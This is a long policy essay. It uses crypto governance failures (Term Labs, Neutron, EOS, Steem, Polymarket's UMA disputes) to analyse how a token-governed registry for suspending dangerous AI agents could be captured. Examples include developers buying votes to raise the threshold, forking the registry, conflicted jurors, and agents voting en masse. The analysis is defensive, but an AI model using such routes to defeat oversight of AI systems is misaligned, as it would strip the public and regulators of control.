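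Even a well-built timelock works only if someone reads the proposals and someone has the power to cancel them. BlockSec recommends appointing a guardian for this, since a delay otherwise only postpones the theft. Term's depositors could veto proposals, according to The Block, but none did. A few days earlier, another DAO was lucky that staff at the exchange Binance noticed a suspicious proposal aimed at its $1.2 million treasury and helped stop it. Faridi (2026) writes in *Binance Security Team Intervenes To Halt Potentially Malicious DAO Governance Proposal Threat* that they caught it with less than 48 hours to go.

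Some projects rely on a security council, a small committee that can change or freeze contracts without waiting for a vote. The council of Superfluid, a payments project, must publish a full explanation within seven days of an emergency action. Superfluid Security Council's *[SECURITY COUNCIL] Disclosure of Immunefi Bug Bounty Report of September 3rd, 2025* reports that developers fixed a fault within 12 hours of a bug report in September 2025. A vote would have taken longer and revealed the bug to potential thieves.

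Arbitrum, a large network built on Ethereum, has a twelve-member council that can take emergency action with nine signatures. After thieves exploited the crypto service Kelp in April 2026, the council intervened to help recover the money. The law firm Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* calls the intervention surprising. Arbitrum's token holders elect the council, so an attacker who could keep winning votes could eventually choose its members.

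The last resort is to stop the ledger. After the Neutron attack, its operators paused it, trapping an estimated $5 million. The validators of Cosmos Hub, who add its blocks, then halted that ledger too, although nobody had broken into it. Its users could not make payments for nearly 25 hours. White's *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* reports that during the halt, validators moved the attacker's holdings of ATOM, the Hub's currency, to an account that several validator companies jointly controlled. Toon puts the amount at about 1.2 million ATOM, worth $2.2 million.

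The halt kept about four fifths of the money from the attacker, and most customers would surely prefer that to strictly following the rules. But the attacker had won the vote under those rules, and a group of companies overrode the result. Term Labs went further after its own losses, closing the vaults to new deposits and permanently removing the DAOs' powers over them. Every defence that worked, except the snapshot, relied on particular people who could overrule the voters or who at least kept watch on their behalf.

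### Buying a higher threshold

The example rule lets a simple majority of the votes cast change its threshold, with no snapshot, timelock or quorum. There is no treasury to steal, but a developer whose agent scored 71 would gain a great deal by raising the threshold from 60 to 75.

Suppose the scheme has 10 million tokens priced at $1, and turnout matches the 6.3% average. If all 630,000 tokens voted go against the developer, it needs slightly more than 630,000 of its own to win. If its buying raises the average price it pays to $1.50, those tokens cost about $945,000. If the agent makes $2 million a month in profit, the developer recovers its money in about two weeks.

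A thief can take a treasury only once, but a higher threshold earns the developer money every month until somebody lowers it. In the takeover condition, V becomes m × t, where m is the monthly profit from keeping the agent in use and t is the number of months before somebody reverses the change. Over a year, V is $24 million in this example, more than twice the market value of all existing tokens. The designers can't make control less valuable by limiting the money the scheme holds, because the profit comes from the developer's business.

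Tokens with such valuable votes probably wouldn't stay at $1, because developers would bid up the price and make a takeover expensive. But the people most willing to pay the higher price would be the developers the scheme is supposed to restrain. Universities and charities that held tokens would also have a growing reason to sell them.

Developers could also use votes against each other. A developer whose agent scored 50 could use its votes to lower the threshold to 57, which would suspend a rival's agent that scored 58. The threshold would then depend partly on which company gained more from moving it, regardless of how dangerous the agents were.

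A known developer has more to lose than an anonymous thief, because regulators could investigate it and hosting companies could refuse its agents. But it could buy tokens through pseudonymous accounts, or argue openly that a threshold of 60 was too cautious, which might be correct. This makes the usual defences harder to apply. A guardian can easily see that a proposal to send a whole vault to a stranger is theft, but to decide whether a threshold of 75 is corrupt or merely mistaken, the guardian must judge how dangerous the agents are, which the vote was supposed to do.

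A late correction would also achieve less than it did at Cosmos Hub, since lowering the threshold again can't undo a break-in.

### Votes that nobody can sell

Instead of selling votes and counting one per token, an AI oversight scheme could weight them by expertise and participation, as ETHOS would. It could record both in tokens that holders cannot transfer. This would prevent an attack like the one on Term Labs, because nobody can acquire ten years' experience of testing AI models a few minutes before a vote.

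Limiting the vote to experts still leaves power with whoever chooses them. That person or body must also settle complaints from rejected candidates and remove members who take bribes. The electorate might also be small. If 40 experts may vote and 12 usually do, a developer needs to win over only seven of them, perhaps with consulting contracts.

Making a token non-transferable doesn't prevent its owner from selling a vote. The owner can vote as a buyer asks or hand over the private key. If the ledger shows how each account voted, the buyer can check that the seller voted as agreed. Secret ballots would make this harder, but they would also make members less accountable.

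A further weakness of reputation earned by taking part is that software can take part with little effort. Balietti and colleagues suggest that AI agents might raise low turnout by watching for proposals and voting on their owners' behalf, but they warn that people could lose control of the decisions. The risk would be greater in an AI scheme, where a developer could run many agents that vote sensibly on minor matters for a year and then vote together for a higher threshold. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 118 papers on AI agents and blockchains and found only isolated work on agents that take part in governance and no common account of the security risks.

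Quadratic voting is meant to limit the power of money while keeping votes open to everyone. In a simple version, a holder's votes equal the square root of the tokens they commit, so 100 tokens give 10 votes and 10,000 tokens give only 100. But someone who splits 10,000 tokens equally among 100 accounts gets 10 votes from each, or 1,000 in total. Somebody therefore has to check that every account belongs to a different person.

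Designers could instead limit what a vote can do. If token holders could raise the threshold by at most two points a year, the developer with a score of 71 would have to win six annual votes before its agent could return, and a takeover would be much less attractive. But the same limit on reductions would make it slow to lower a threshold that turned out to be dangerously high. Allowing quick reductions would solve that but also let a developer that bought a majority cheaply suspend its rivals overnight.

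## Control of EOS and Steem by their own operators

Term Labs and Neutron lost money to strangers who bought votes. On EOS and Steem, two large ledgers with elected operators, control went to insiders: those operators, the exchanges that held other people's tokens and, on Steem, the new owner of the founding company.

### How delegated voting works

Both ledgers used delegated proof of stake, in which token holders elect a small committee of operators who take turns adding blocks. A small committee can add blocks quickly, and *Understanding the Decentralization of DPoS* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) reports that EOS produced one every half second.

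EOS users voted by freezing some of their tokens and voting for up to 30 candidates. The 21 candidates with the most support became the operators, and any 15 of them could approve a change. *Characterizing Coin-Based Voting Governance in DPoS Blockchains* (Li, Xu and Duan, 2023) explains that such a committee can block users, replace their private keys and reverse confirmed payments.

EOS voters did not have to split their votes among candidates. Someone with 10 tokens who backed 30 candidates gave each of them 10 votes, as CoinDesk's *Vote Buying Scandal Stokes Fears of EOS Governance Failure* explains. This favoured large holders. Suppose voters hold 100 tokens in total and one of them owns 51. He can give 51 votes to each of 21 candidates and fill all 21 seats, because no rival can get more than 49. If voters had to split their votes, as they do on a similar ledger called Tron, his 51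 tokens would win about 11 seats against well-organised opponents. He would need about 68 tokens to win the 15 seats required to control the ledger.

### A constitution that nobody ratified

The company Block.one raised $4.1 billion by selling EOS tokens, and the ledger went live in June 2018. MIT Technology Review reported that the top 100 holders owned around 75% of the tokens.

EOS was meant to avoid another fight like the one over The DAO. *The Governed Blockchain*, an advocate's case for governed ledgers, proposed keeping them open to everyone but adding "a modicum of classical institutions", meaning rules and ways to enforce them. EOS had an interim constitution that banned vote-buying and sent disputes to a panel, the EOS Core Arbitration Forum (ECAF). Nobody could take a member's property without consent unless an arbitrator or a referendum ordered it. To amend the constitution, holders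 of at least 15% of all tokens had to vote, and the yes side had to keep a clear lead for 30 days, although token holders had never ratified the constitution itself.

Within days, the operators asked ECAF to order a freeze on accounts whose private keys thieves had obtained by tricking some buyers. Only a 72-hour lock was stopping the thieves from moving the tokens. ECAF replied that it had no authority under an interim constitution. On June 17 the 21 operators reviewed the evidence themselves and unanimously froze seven accounts. The freeze needed all 21 because any operator that ignored it could have processed a thief's transfer when its turn came to add transactions.

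EOS New York, one of the operators, wrote about the decision in *An Explanation of the Emergency Actions Taken on 17 June 2018* (2018), saying that the operators had found themselves acting "as both executive and judiciary". It filed a complaint with ECAF against all 21 operators, including itself. ECAF approved the freeze two days later, according to The Next Web.

ECAF then ordered the operators to freeze 27 more accounts and said it would give its reasons later, as CoinDesk's *EOS' Blockchain Arbitrator Orders Freeze of 27 Accounts* (2018) reports. On June 24 a forged order appeared, telling operators to ban accounts and move property. EOS New York's *The State of EOS Governance* (2018) reports that the company had to "ask around" to check it, because ECAF kept no central list of its orders and did not issue them on the ledger. EOS New York stopped carrying out ECAF's orders until it could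 verify them.

Digital signatures would have solved the forgery problem with little extra work, since every EOS payment already needed one, but they would not have given ECAF any authority or supplied the missing reasons. The first freeze was probably a good decision. The victims had shown that the accounts were theirs, and the operators moved no tokens, so they could have undone a mistake. But it also showed that the operators could act together without anyone's permission.

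They did so again in 2019, after EOS New York proposed replacing the constitution with a user agreement. In the referendum, 99% of the 17 million tokens cast were in favor, according to CryptoSlate, but turnout was 1.74%, short of the required 15%. In April, 15 of the 21 operators adopted the agreement anyway.

Ferreira treats this as a breach of the existing constitution. CoinDesk's *Everyone's Worst Fears About EOS Are Proving True* points out that the 15% rule came from a document that had never passed a referendum either, which gave the operators a possible defence. That defence is not reassuring, because it implies that the only limit on the operators had ever been the need for 15 of them to agree.

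### Operators who voted for each other

The new agreement did not mention vote-buying. A top operator earned about 900 EOS a day, or more than $1 million a year, and could now openly share this income with supporters. An operator called Newpool said it gave token holders more than 90% of its rewards, which it thought would encourage them to participate. Operators who spent their income on software tools for other users found it hard to compete. One of them, EOS Tribe, quit in September 2019.

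Operators had probably been trading votes before then. A leaked spreadsheet from September 2018, allegedly made by an employee of the exchange Huobi, listed 20 other operators that Huobi voted for, 16 of which voted for Huobi in return. Block.one's *Statement* (2018) called such claims unverified but said the company might start voting to protect the elections. Block.one was the largest token holder and could have chosen most of the operators, but a year later it had not voted. Ferreira writes that by 2020 the top two operators were using 90% to 95% of their votes for each other.

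Liu and colleagues analysed 135 million EOS blocks from June 2018 to August 2020. Only 4.87% of the accounts that had frozen tokens ever voted, and the richest 5% of voters held more than 95% of the voters' stake. Of the 615 accounts that stood for election to the committee, only 62 ever served, and its membership hardly changed after September 2019. One account created 53 proxies (accounts that vote on other people's behalf), and all 53 voted only for the same candidate. Liu and colleagues cannot prove that one person controlled all the proxies, but it is hard to think of another explanation.

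Exchanges had an advantage over other candidates. An exchange holds the private keys to the tokens its customers keep there, so it can vote with those tokens. Few exchanges let customers cast their own votes.

The operators did not always act for themselves. Block.one was due to receive about 27,400 EOS a day for years, and by 2021 many users thought it had stopped the software development it had promised. That December the operators ended the payments. EOS Network Foundation's *ENF Statement on EOS Network Actions Taken on December 8th* argues that the process was fair because operators signed publicly over about a week, which gave token holders time to vote them out. The process was much better than the 2018 freeze, but the foundation concedes that it is hard to know whether operators represent the people with the most at stake.

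### How exchanges helped to take over Steem

Steem was the ledger behind Steemit, a blogging site that paid its authors in tokens. In February 2020 Justin Sun, the founder of Tron, bought the company that ran the site. The purchase gave him 30% of all Steem tokens, according to *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs. Steem's elected operators feared he would dominate the ledger, so on February 24 they installed a soft fork that disabled the voting power of those tokens.

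A week later, the exchanges Huobi, Binance and Poloniex committed more than 42 million tokens to the election, as The Block's *Tron takeover?* reports. They held these tokens for their customers. With the exchanges' votes, Steemit replaced all top 20 operators and installed a hard fork that restored its own voting power.

Li and colleagues found that the takeover took less than an hour. They reconstructed Steem's elections day by day and measured how many seats would have changed hands if any one voter had stayed away. No single voter decided more than about a fifth of the seats before the takeover, but one voter decided nearly all of them for months afterwards. The share of tokens frozen for voting jumped from about 50% to 65%, which suggests that about 15% of the supply, which nobody had previously voted with, was enough to take control of the ledger.

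Sun said he was protecting "the sanctity of private property" and called the old operators "malicious hackers", according to ForkLog. He had a reasonable complaint, since they had disabled the votes of tokens he had just paid for. The exchanges' conduct is harder to defend, because they froze and voted with other people's property. The Block's *Justin Sun stands by TRON's decision to overturn community governance rule* (2020) reports that several Steemit employees resigned and that Huobi and Binance denied taking bribes and withdrew their votes, but by then Steemit could already vote again.

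Sun's opponents then copied the ledger and started a rival called Hive, leaving out the tokens that Steemit had owned.

### Ferreira's case that power only moved

Ferreira argues that ledgers have not removed the need to trust people. Users who once trusted a bank now have to trust developers, foundations and companies that they often know less about, an arrangement he calls a technocracy. The Ethereum Foundation, for example, discloses little about how it makes decisions, and outsiders cannot easily tell how Bitcoin's core developers are chosen or paid.

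Ferreira's evidence includes a dispute over the size limit on Bitcoin's blocks, which caps the number of payments each can hold. In 2016 and 2017, major mining companies and other businesses wanted to raise the limit, but the core developers opposed them and won. He also cites ProgPoW, a proposal to change the calculation that Ethereum's computers performed under proof of work. It received 93% support in a community vote, but developers shelved it after financial projects objected and Vitalik Buterin, who had no formal veto, expressed doubts.

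The Bitcoin case is good evidence that developers had influence, but it also suggests a limit on corporate power. Ferreira estimates that one company, Bitmain, controls about 75% of the market for Bitcoin mining equipment. Yet Ferreira and Li's *Corporate capture of blockchain governance* reports that a mining group affiliated with Bitmain was on the losing side and helped launch a breakaway currency, Bitcoin Cash. The ProgPoW figure is a percentage of those who voted, so it may overstate how many users wanted the change.

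The word "technocracy" describes Bitcoin and Ethereum better than EOS or Steem. Bitcoin's developers had to persuade people to keep running their software, while EOS's operators needed only each other's approval and won their seats mainly with tokens.

### What openness and exit achieved

These struggles at least happened in public, and Ferreira writes that blockchains have made governance failures "observable." Li and colleagues could recreate two years of daily elections because the votes were on the ledger, which nobody could do for the board of a private bank. But the ledger did not show who owned the 53 proxies or what Sun had told the exchanges. Publicity also did not change many votes. After the Steem takeover, someone set up an EOS proxy that promised never to vote for exchanges. Aloha EOS's *not4exchange Proxy* lists its total support as 1,107 EOS.

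Members could also leave. *Chapter 11. De-Governance*, written from Hive's side, argues that users with established reputations can regroup on a new ledger after a takeover, even if they own few tokens. Steem users did this when they moved to Hive. Leaving can also produce better rules. Telos, which broke away from EOS, capped every account at 40,000 tokens at launch to limit the power of large holders.

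A ledger's software is easy to copy, but the users and businesses that make the ledger useful may not move to the copy. Ferreira thinks this keeps many dissatisfied people on the existing ledger. Breaking away also does not settle the argument. Bitcoin Cash, which had broken away from Bitcoin, split in two in November 2018.

### Who would run the registry

The example rule does not specify who runs the ledger. If the ledger worked like EOS, any 15 of its 21 operators could restore a suspended agent or change the threshold without a token vote. They could also refuse to record a laboratory's report. Any seven could halt the registry, because 15 operators must confirm each block.

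AI developers would have the technical skill, but they would be ruling on their own products. They could also trade favours, as EOS's operators seem to have done. A developer whose agent scored 71 might help a rival erase a score of 68 and expect the same in return.

Cloud firms could enforce a suspension quickly because they host the agents, but some of the largest also sell their own AI models. Choosing other operators might not remove the cloud firms' influence, since those operators might rent computers from the same firms. Crowdfund Insider (2018) reported that EOS's operators apparently relied largely on Amazon's and Google's clouds.

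States have a better claim to represent the public, and a treaty could assign them seats that nobody can buy, though each would still be tempted to protect its own developers. But governments that could agree on who makes the rules might not need a distributed ledger. P2P Foundation's *Vili Lehdonvirta on the Problem of Governance in Distributed Ledger Technologies* quotes the economic sociologist, who calls this the "governance paradox": "once you master it, you no longer need it". He is right about most schemes, but governments that distrusted each other's record-keeping could still use one to log evidence, with a copy in each capital and no token elections.

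If token holders chose the operators or the threshold, exchanges could gain control as they did on Steem. With 10 million tokens and a turnout of 6.3%, an exchange that held 700,000 tokens for customers could change the threshold on its own without buying any tokens. The scheme could forbid exchanges from voting with customers' tokens, but someone would have to find out which accounts belonged to exchanges.

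### When leaving is a way to escape the rule

P2P Foundation's *Blockchain Technology and Polycentric Governance* suggests that insiders will accept a ledger's governance as legitimate if the people it affects can take part and everyone can leave. It treats whether outsiders accept it as a separate question. Most people a dangerous AI agent might harm would be outsiders. A hospital, for example, cannot protect itself from an agent by moving to another registry, the way a blogger who disliked Sun could move to Hive.

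Developers, on the other hand, could leave too easily. A developer whose agent scored 71 could copy the registry, set the threshold at 80 and invite others to join. If hosting companies accepted both registries, the agent would keep running, and the registries might compete for developers by raising their thresholds. Accepting only the original would stop the developer from avoiding the rule, but a hospital would then have no other registry to use if developers took control of that one.

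Leaving could help if the hosting companies left together. If developers captured the registry and raised the threshold to 90, the companies could switch to a copy that kept it at 60 and excluded the developers' tokens, much as Hive's founders excluded Steemit's. Some companies, though, would lose paying customers by switching. A law could require them all to use the registry recognised by a named regulator, but the hospital would then depend on that regulator for its protection.

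## Polymarket and the settling of facts by token vote

Token holders on EOS and Steem voted on who would run a ledger, while token holders on Polymarket vote on facts, such as whether a president wore a suit. Polymarket is a prediction market that keeps its accounts on the Polygon ledger. Its users trade shares that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a "Yes" share that costs 12 cents implies a chance of about 12%.

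The smart contract that holds the bets needs someone to report what happened. Since 2022 Polymarket has relied on UMA (Universal Market Access), a separate project with its own token, to do this. When traders disagree about an outcome, UMA's token holders decide who gets paid.

### How an optimistic oracle reaches an answer

UMA calls its oracle "optimistic" because it accepts any answer that nobody challenges. On Polymarket the process has five steps:

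1. **Proposal.** Someone posts an answer and a deposit, which Miller (2026), in *Understanding the Financial Dynamics of Polymarket's Dispute Resolution*, puts at $750.
2. **Challenge.** For two hours, anyone who disagrees can post a matching deposit. If nobody does, the answer is final, and the proposer gets the deposit back with a small reward.
3. **Second round.** The first challenge leads to a new proposal, which anyone can challenge again.
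4. **Vote.** After a second challenge, the question goes to UMA's token holders. Each has 24 hours to submit a hash of their vote and another 24 hours to reveal the vote itself. Votes count in proportion to the tokens each holder has deposited.
5. **Penalty.** Voters on the losing side forfeit part of their deposited tokens to the winners. UMA's *DVM 2.0*, which describes the voting system, adds that holders who don't vote also lose tokens.

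OpenZeppelin (2022), a security firm that audited the voting program, described a simple majority with a minimum turnout as the requirement to pass a vote. A 2025 survey of prediction markets, also titled *SoK*, gives a higher threshold of 65%.

Few questions get as far as a vote. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports that people challenge about 1.5% of proposals. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of the challenges it studied arose because someone had proposed an answer too early, an easy mistake to spot. For ordinary questions the system is quick and cheap, and nobody has to trust the proposer.

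### Why a voter might tell the truth, or not

The theory behind the vote comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. He noticed that people who cannot talk to each other often coordinate by choosing whatever stands out. When he asked people where they would meet a stranger in New York, many picked Grand Central Terminal at noon. Such an answer is called a focal point, or Schelling point. UMA's designers expect the truth to be the focal point of a vote. Each voter wants to be in the majority and expects the others to vote for the truth, so each votes for it too.

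Hiding the votes for the first day should stop people from copying the largest holders, although nothing stops a large holder from announcing how they voted on Discord, the chat service where voters debate disputes. Secrecy also does not rule out bribery, because a voter can show a briber the text behind the hash, and the briber can hash it and compare. Asianet Newsable's *How UMA Turns Game Theory Into Data Integrity* goes too far when it repeats UMA's claim that secrecy defeats bribery because a briber cannot check how anyone voted.

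A bigger weakness is that the system penalizes voters who lose, whether or not they were wrong. A voter who expects the others to choose a false answer loses money by telling the truth, and one who has also bet on the outcome may gain by trying to make the false answer win.

Suppose a false answer will certainly fail without one particular voter's support. Let p be the chance that her vote makes it win, B the amount her bet would then pay, and L the penalty if it fails anyway. Ignoring the small rewards for honest voting, she gains on average from voting for the false answer if

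p × B > (1 − p) × L

Say she has deposited 500,000 tokens worth 51 cents each, or $255,000, and the penalty is 0.1% of that, or $255. Her bet would pay $20,000. If she has a 2% chance of swinging the vote, her expected gain is $400 and her expected penalty is about $250, so lying is profitable on average. It would be unprofitable only if her chance were below about 1.3%. With a penalty of 5%, or $12,750, she would need a 39% chance to break even. These penalties are invented, but they illustrate how little a small penalty deters a voter with a large bet.

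A second deterrent is that a scandal could lower the price of UMA's token. If the price fell by 10%, this voter would lose $25,500, more than she won. But as Liu and colleagues point out, that loss doesn't depend on how much someone can gain from a given market, and none of it goes to the traders who lost their money. A voter with a $200,000 bet could easily accept it. She also wouldn't need to buy a majority, as the attacker at Term Labs did, if she already held enough tokens to decide a close vote.

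### A minerals deal, a suit and a bitcoin sale

In March 2025, traders had exchanged about $7 million in a Polymarket market on whether Ukraine would agree to a US minerals deal before April. Someone proposed resolving the market as "Yes" although the two countries had not reached an agreement. Other traders challenged the proposal, and Polymarket said publicly that it was too early to resolve the market. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*, a large holder of UMA tokens then cast a substantial number of votes for "Yes", and "Yes" won.

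Polymarket admitted that the result went against its own clarification, but refused refunds because "this wasn't a market failure". It seems to have been one, since the process paid the wrong people even though the evidence was public and not especially ambiguous. The case also illustrates how, as *SoK* describes, voters who know the truth may be afraid to vote for it once they see large token holders backing something else.

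The facts were clearer in the next big dispute, but people disagreed about what they meant. Traders bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit between May 22 and June 30, 2025. He went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) explains that some traders called this a suit, while others objected that it lacked traditional elements such as a tie. A menswear expert told *Wired* that the outfit met the technical definition but that most people wouldn't think of it as a suit.

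The first proposed answer was "Yes", but after nine days of disputes the final answer was "No". The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* puts total trading at $242 million, more than half of it in the last six days, after the market should have closed. By then people were betting largely on how UMA token holders would vote. Losing traders accused large holders of manipulation. UMA's co-founder, Hart Lambur, denied it, and The Defiant found no proof.

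A more innocent explanation is that voters were following precedent. In May, UMA's voters had decided that a similar outfit was not a suit, so a voter who wanted to be in the majority could reasonably expect others to decide the same way again. Courts follow precedents too, but UMA's vote produces only a result, while courts give reasons, and a later court can explain why a new case differs.

The third dispute was over a market, with more than $60 million in trading, on whether the bitcoin-holding company Strategy (formerly MicroStrategy) would sell any bitcoin by May 31, 2026. Strategy sold 32 bitcoins for about $2.5 million between May 26 and May 31, but disclosed the sale only on June 1. That day Polymarket added a note to the market saying that confirmation after the deadline did not count. The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026)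 reports that 98.6% of the voting power then went to "No".

The question was when Strategy would sell, and the sale fell inside the window. Supporters of "No" still had a reasonable point, since a market has to close at some time and traders need to know which evidence counts. A rule requiring public confirmation by the deadline would have been fair if traders had known about it when they placed their bets. One trader, who claimed to have lost $500,000, argued that UMA's voters had no choice once Polymarket had posted the new rule. If so, the vote showed only how well they had read Polymarket's note.

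A smaller market supports this reading. It asked whether President Trump would talk to China's President Xi Jinping in March 2026. Trump told reporters that they had spoken, but Chinese state media never confirmed it. In *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*, an investigation for *Barron's*, Devor (2026) reports that a voter with roughly 10% of the votes announced "Yes" on Discord, and the implied chance of "Yes" climbed to 96.5%. Polymarket then said that there was no consensus of credible reporting. Dozens of voters switched, and the market ended at "No".

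Polymarket cannot formally overrule a UMA vote, and in the minerals dispute the voters ignored Polymarket. But it writes the clarifications, which often gives it more influence over a close question than the voters have.

### Voters with money on the answer

UMA's rules don't prevent people from voting on their own bets. *The Wall Street Journal*, *Barron's* and Bloomberg all analysed the public records in 2026. The *Journal* published its investigation as *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes* (Osipovich and Kessler, 2026). *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) summarises the *Journal*'s figures, and Outlook Money's *How Nine Crypto Wallets Influence Billion-Dollar Polymarket Disputes* summarises Bloomberg's.

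| Analysis | Voters' own bets | Concentration of votes |
|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* | At least one voter had a direct stake in about 20% of disputes | The ten largest wallets had over half the votes in most disputes |
| *Barron's* | Voters had active bets in 36 of 50 sampled disputes (72%) | One voter had about 10% of the votes on Trump and Xi |
| Bloomberg | No comparable figure | Nine wallets cast about half of all votes over three years |

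The gap between 20% and 72% is too large to be sampling error. Devor drew a random sample from one four-month period and looked for voters with active bets. The *Journal* may have covered a different period, or required stronger evidence that a voting wallet and a betting account belonged to the same person. It linked at least 60% of active voters to Polymarket accounts, which means many voters could have had a conflict of interest. Both figures could be too low, because voters can bet from accounts that nobody has linked to them.

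The figures on concentration differ because Bloomberg added up three years of votes, while the *Journal* looked at the ten largest wallets in each dispute, which can change from one dispute to the next. *SoK* found in 2025 that five wallets controlled 45.6% of the votes and that the top 13 had more than 65%, enough to settle a question. One person can own several wallets, so even fewer people may control these votes.

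In all 36 of the disputes that Devor identified, the voters with bets voted for the answer that would pay them. This doesn't prove they were dishonest, since honest people bet on what they believe and would often vote the same way. Lambur replied that these votes "didn't shift the overall vote outcome at all". That may be true if one subtracts them from the total, but it leaves out their effect on other voters, who are trying to guess the majority and can read what large holders write on Discord.

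Polymarket answered that only 0.21% of its markets had led to a UMA vote in the previous 12 months, and that the penalties discourage anyone from voting "against a verifiable outcome". The low rate is a good reason not to call the whole platform unreliable, but the disputed markets are often large. By Bloomberg's count, UMA's voters settled 230 contracts in April 2026, with more than $1 billion in total trading. Disputes also tend to reach a vote when the outcome is difficult to verify, which is when the penalties offer the least protection.

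A prominent voter known as Scout, whom the group UMA.rocks had removed over allegations of market manipulation, openly defended the conflicts. He admitted to regularly voting on markets in which he had bets, and told the *Journal* that the choice was between "traders with a conflict of interest, or morons with no conflict of interest". His argument has some merit, because people who spend a week studying the wording of an Iranian ceasefire usually do so because they have money on it.

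### What has changed since

In August 2025 UMA limited the right to propose answers on Polymarket to an approved list of people, though anyone can still challenge an answer. This should reduce premature proposals, but it doesn't affect who votes. Polymarket's separate US platform doesn't use UMA. Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, has called the current process "messy" and promised improvements. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, July 2026) reports on a lawsuit alleging that the process is open to manipulation.

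Liu and colleagues propose keeping the vote but adding a trusted reviewer above it. Anyone who thinks voters chose a false answer could pay a deposit and appeal. If the reviewer agreed, the payout would stand, but the voters who backed the false answer would lose the tokens they had put behind it, and the money would compensate the traders.

Their scheme would hold a vote only if enough money was at risk. If G is the most that anyone could gain from a false result and a is the share of votes needed to win, voters must together put up at least G/a. With a possible gain of $1 million and a threshold of 65%, the minimum is about $1.54 million. An attacker would have to control 65% of that money, or $1 million, and would lose at least as much as they could gain from the false result. The scheme also prevents voters from counting the same tokens in full towards several markets at once.

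Voters would also need payment for their time. In a simulation based on Polymarket's history, Liu and colleagues estimated that $120 or less per market would attract enough voters in 99% of the markets their scheme accepted, under moderate assumptions about the cost of checking evidence. The scheme improves on UMA's penalties, but it works only if the reviewer is honest and competent, and the proof assumes that every question has a correct answer. The scheme would have helped with the minerals deal, but much less with the suit.

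Software could take over some of the reading. Wen and colleagues gave five AI models 259 disputed questions and told them to use only information from before UMA's decision. The best model, DeepSeek V3.1, matched UMA's decision on 232 of them (89.58%). This suggests that many disputes are not very hard, though matching UMA's decision isn't the same as being right. The best model at predicting from a market's rules whether a dispute would arise was correct 57% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The researchers conclude that most disputes come from confusing events and conflicting reports rather than bad wording.

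### Random jurors and company staff

Kleros, which has run a dispute service on Ethereum since 2018, uses small panels of jurors instead of a vote of all token holders. People who want to be jurors deposit tokens, and a program draws the panel at random, giving those with larger deposits a better chance. Jurors who vote with the majority earn a fee, and the others lose part of their deposit. A party who loses can pay to appeal to a larger panel, and panels typically grow from three jurors to seven and then fifteen.

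Random selection makes it harder to arrange a result in advance. The table shows the chance that an attacker controls most of a panel if each seat is drawn independently.

| Jurors on the panel | Attacker has 20% of deposits | Attacker has 60% of deposits |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.4% | 64.8% |
| 7 | 3.3% | 71.0% |
| 15 | 0.4% | 78.7% |

Appeals therefore protect well against an attacker who holds a small share of the deposits, but they make things worse if the attacker holds most of them, because a larger panel reflects the whole pool more closely. They also make things worse when most potential jurors share an honest mistake.

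Kleros also depends on focal points, but a criticism in Oxford Law Blogs (2026) is that the cases that reach a jury often lack one. If the fair outcome were obvious, the parties would usually settle to save the cost of a hearing. This argument is weaker for Polymarket's many premature proposals, where the right answer is clearly "not yet". But it fits the market described in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026), where traders disputed whether an interim agreement counted as a "permanent" peace.

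Kalshi, Polymarket's main rival, has its own staff decide outcomes. A US regulator supervises it, and traders know whom to blame. Kalshi told Devor that it avoids disputes by writing contracts with "provisions for all possible event scenarios". No contract can cover every scenario, for the same reasons The DAO's code could not. The findings of Wen and colleagues suggest that careful wording prevents only some disputes. Traders must also trust a company that wants to keep its biggest customers happy.

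Still, Kalshi's staff can ask questions, explain a decision and correct an obvious error without having to persuade token voters. Hyperliquid, another trading platform, settles its markets with automated data feeds, which require neither staff nor voters. Feeds can settle questions such as the price of bitcoin at noon, but not whether a jacket counts as a suit.

### Whether the agent really scored 71

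A test score looks more like a bitcoin price than a suit, but people have to decide what goes into it.

Suppose the laboratory reports 71 for an agent that broke into the simulated company network. The test is supposed to measure what an agent can do without help. The developer reads the logs and finds that the agent used an administrator's password that somebody had left in a file by mistake when setting up the test. Without the points it earned that way, the agent would have scored 58, below the threshold of 60. The laboratory replies that real companies leave passwords in files all the time. Both arguments are reasonable, and the agent's suspension depends on which one the jurors accept.

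If the scheme penalised jurors for voting with the minority, as UMA and Kleros do, each would look for the answer the others were likely to choose, and the published score of 71 would be the obvious one. Appeals would then tend to confirm the laboratory's figure even when the developer had a good case. The example rule instead pays jurors a flat fee however they vote. This removes the penalty for dissent, but it also gives jurors no financial reason to read the logs, which might take an expert two days.

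Most people who can read those logs work for AI developers, their rivals or the laboratories that test for them. Suppose a juror on a panel of seven owns shares that would gain $10,000 if the agent returned. If each of the other six is equally likely to vote either way, the chance that they split three to three is 20/64, or about 31%. Voting for the agent's return is then worth about $3,100 to the juror, and no penalty offsets that gain. Each vote is worth more on a small panel to anyone with an interest in the result.

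Such conflicts would also be harder to find than Polymarket's, where reporters could compare votes with bets because both were on public ledgers. A juror's shares, consulting contracts and hopes of a job are not recorded there. The scheme would need named jurors who declare their interests, step aside when they have a conflict and publish their reasons. Drawing them at random from a vetted list would keep the main advantage of Kleros. Someone would have to do the vetting, and a court should be able to review the decisions. The ledger could still hold the test logs and the rulings, so that later panels could follow earlier rulings or explain why a new case differs.

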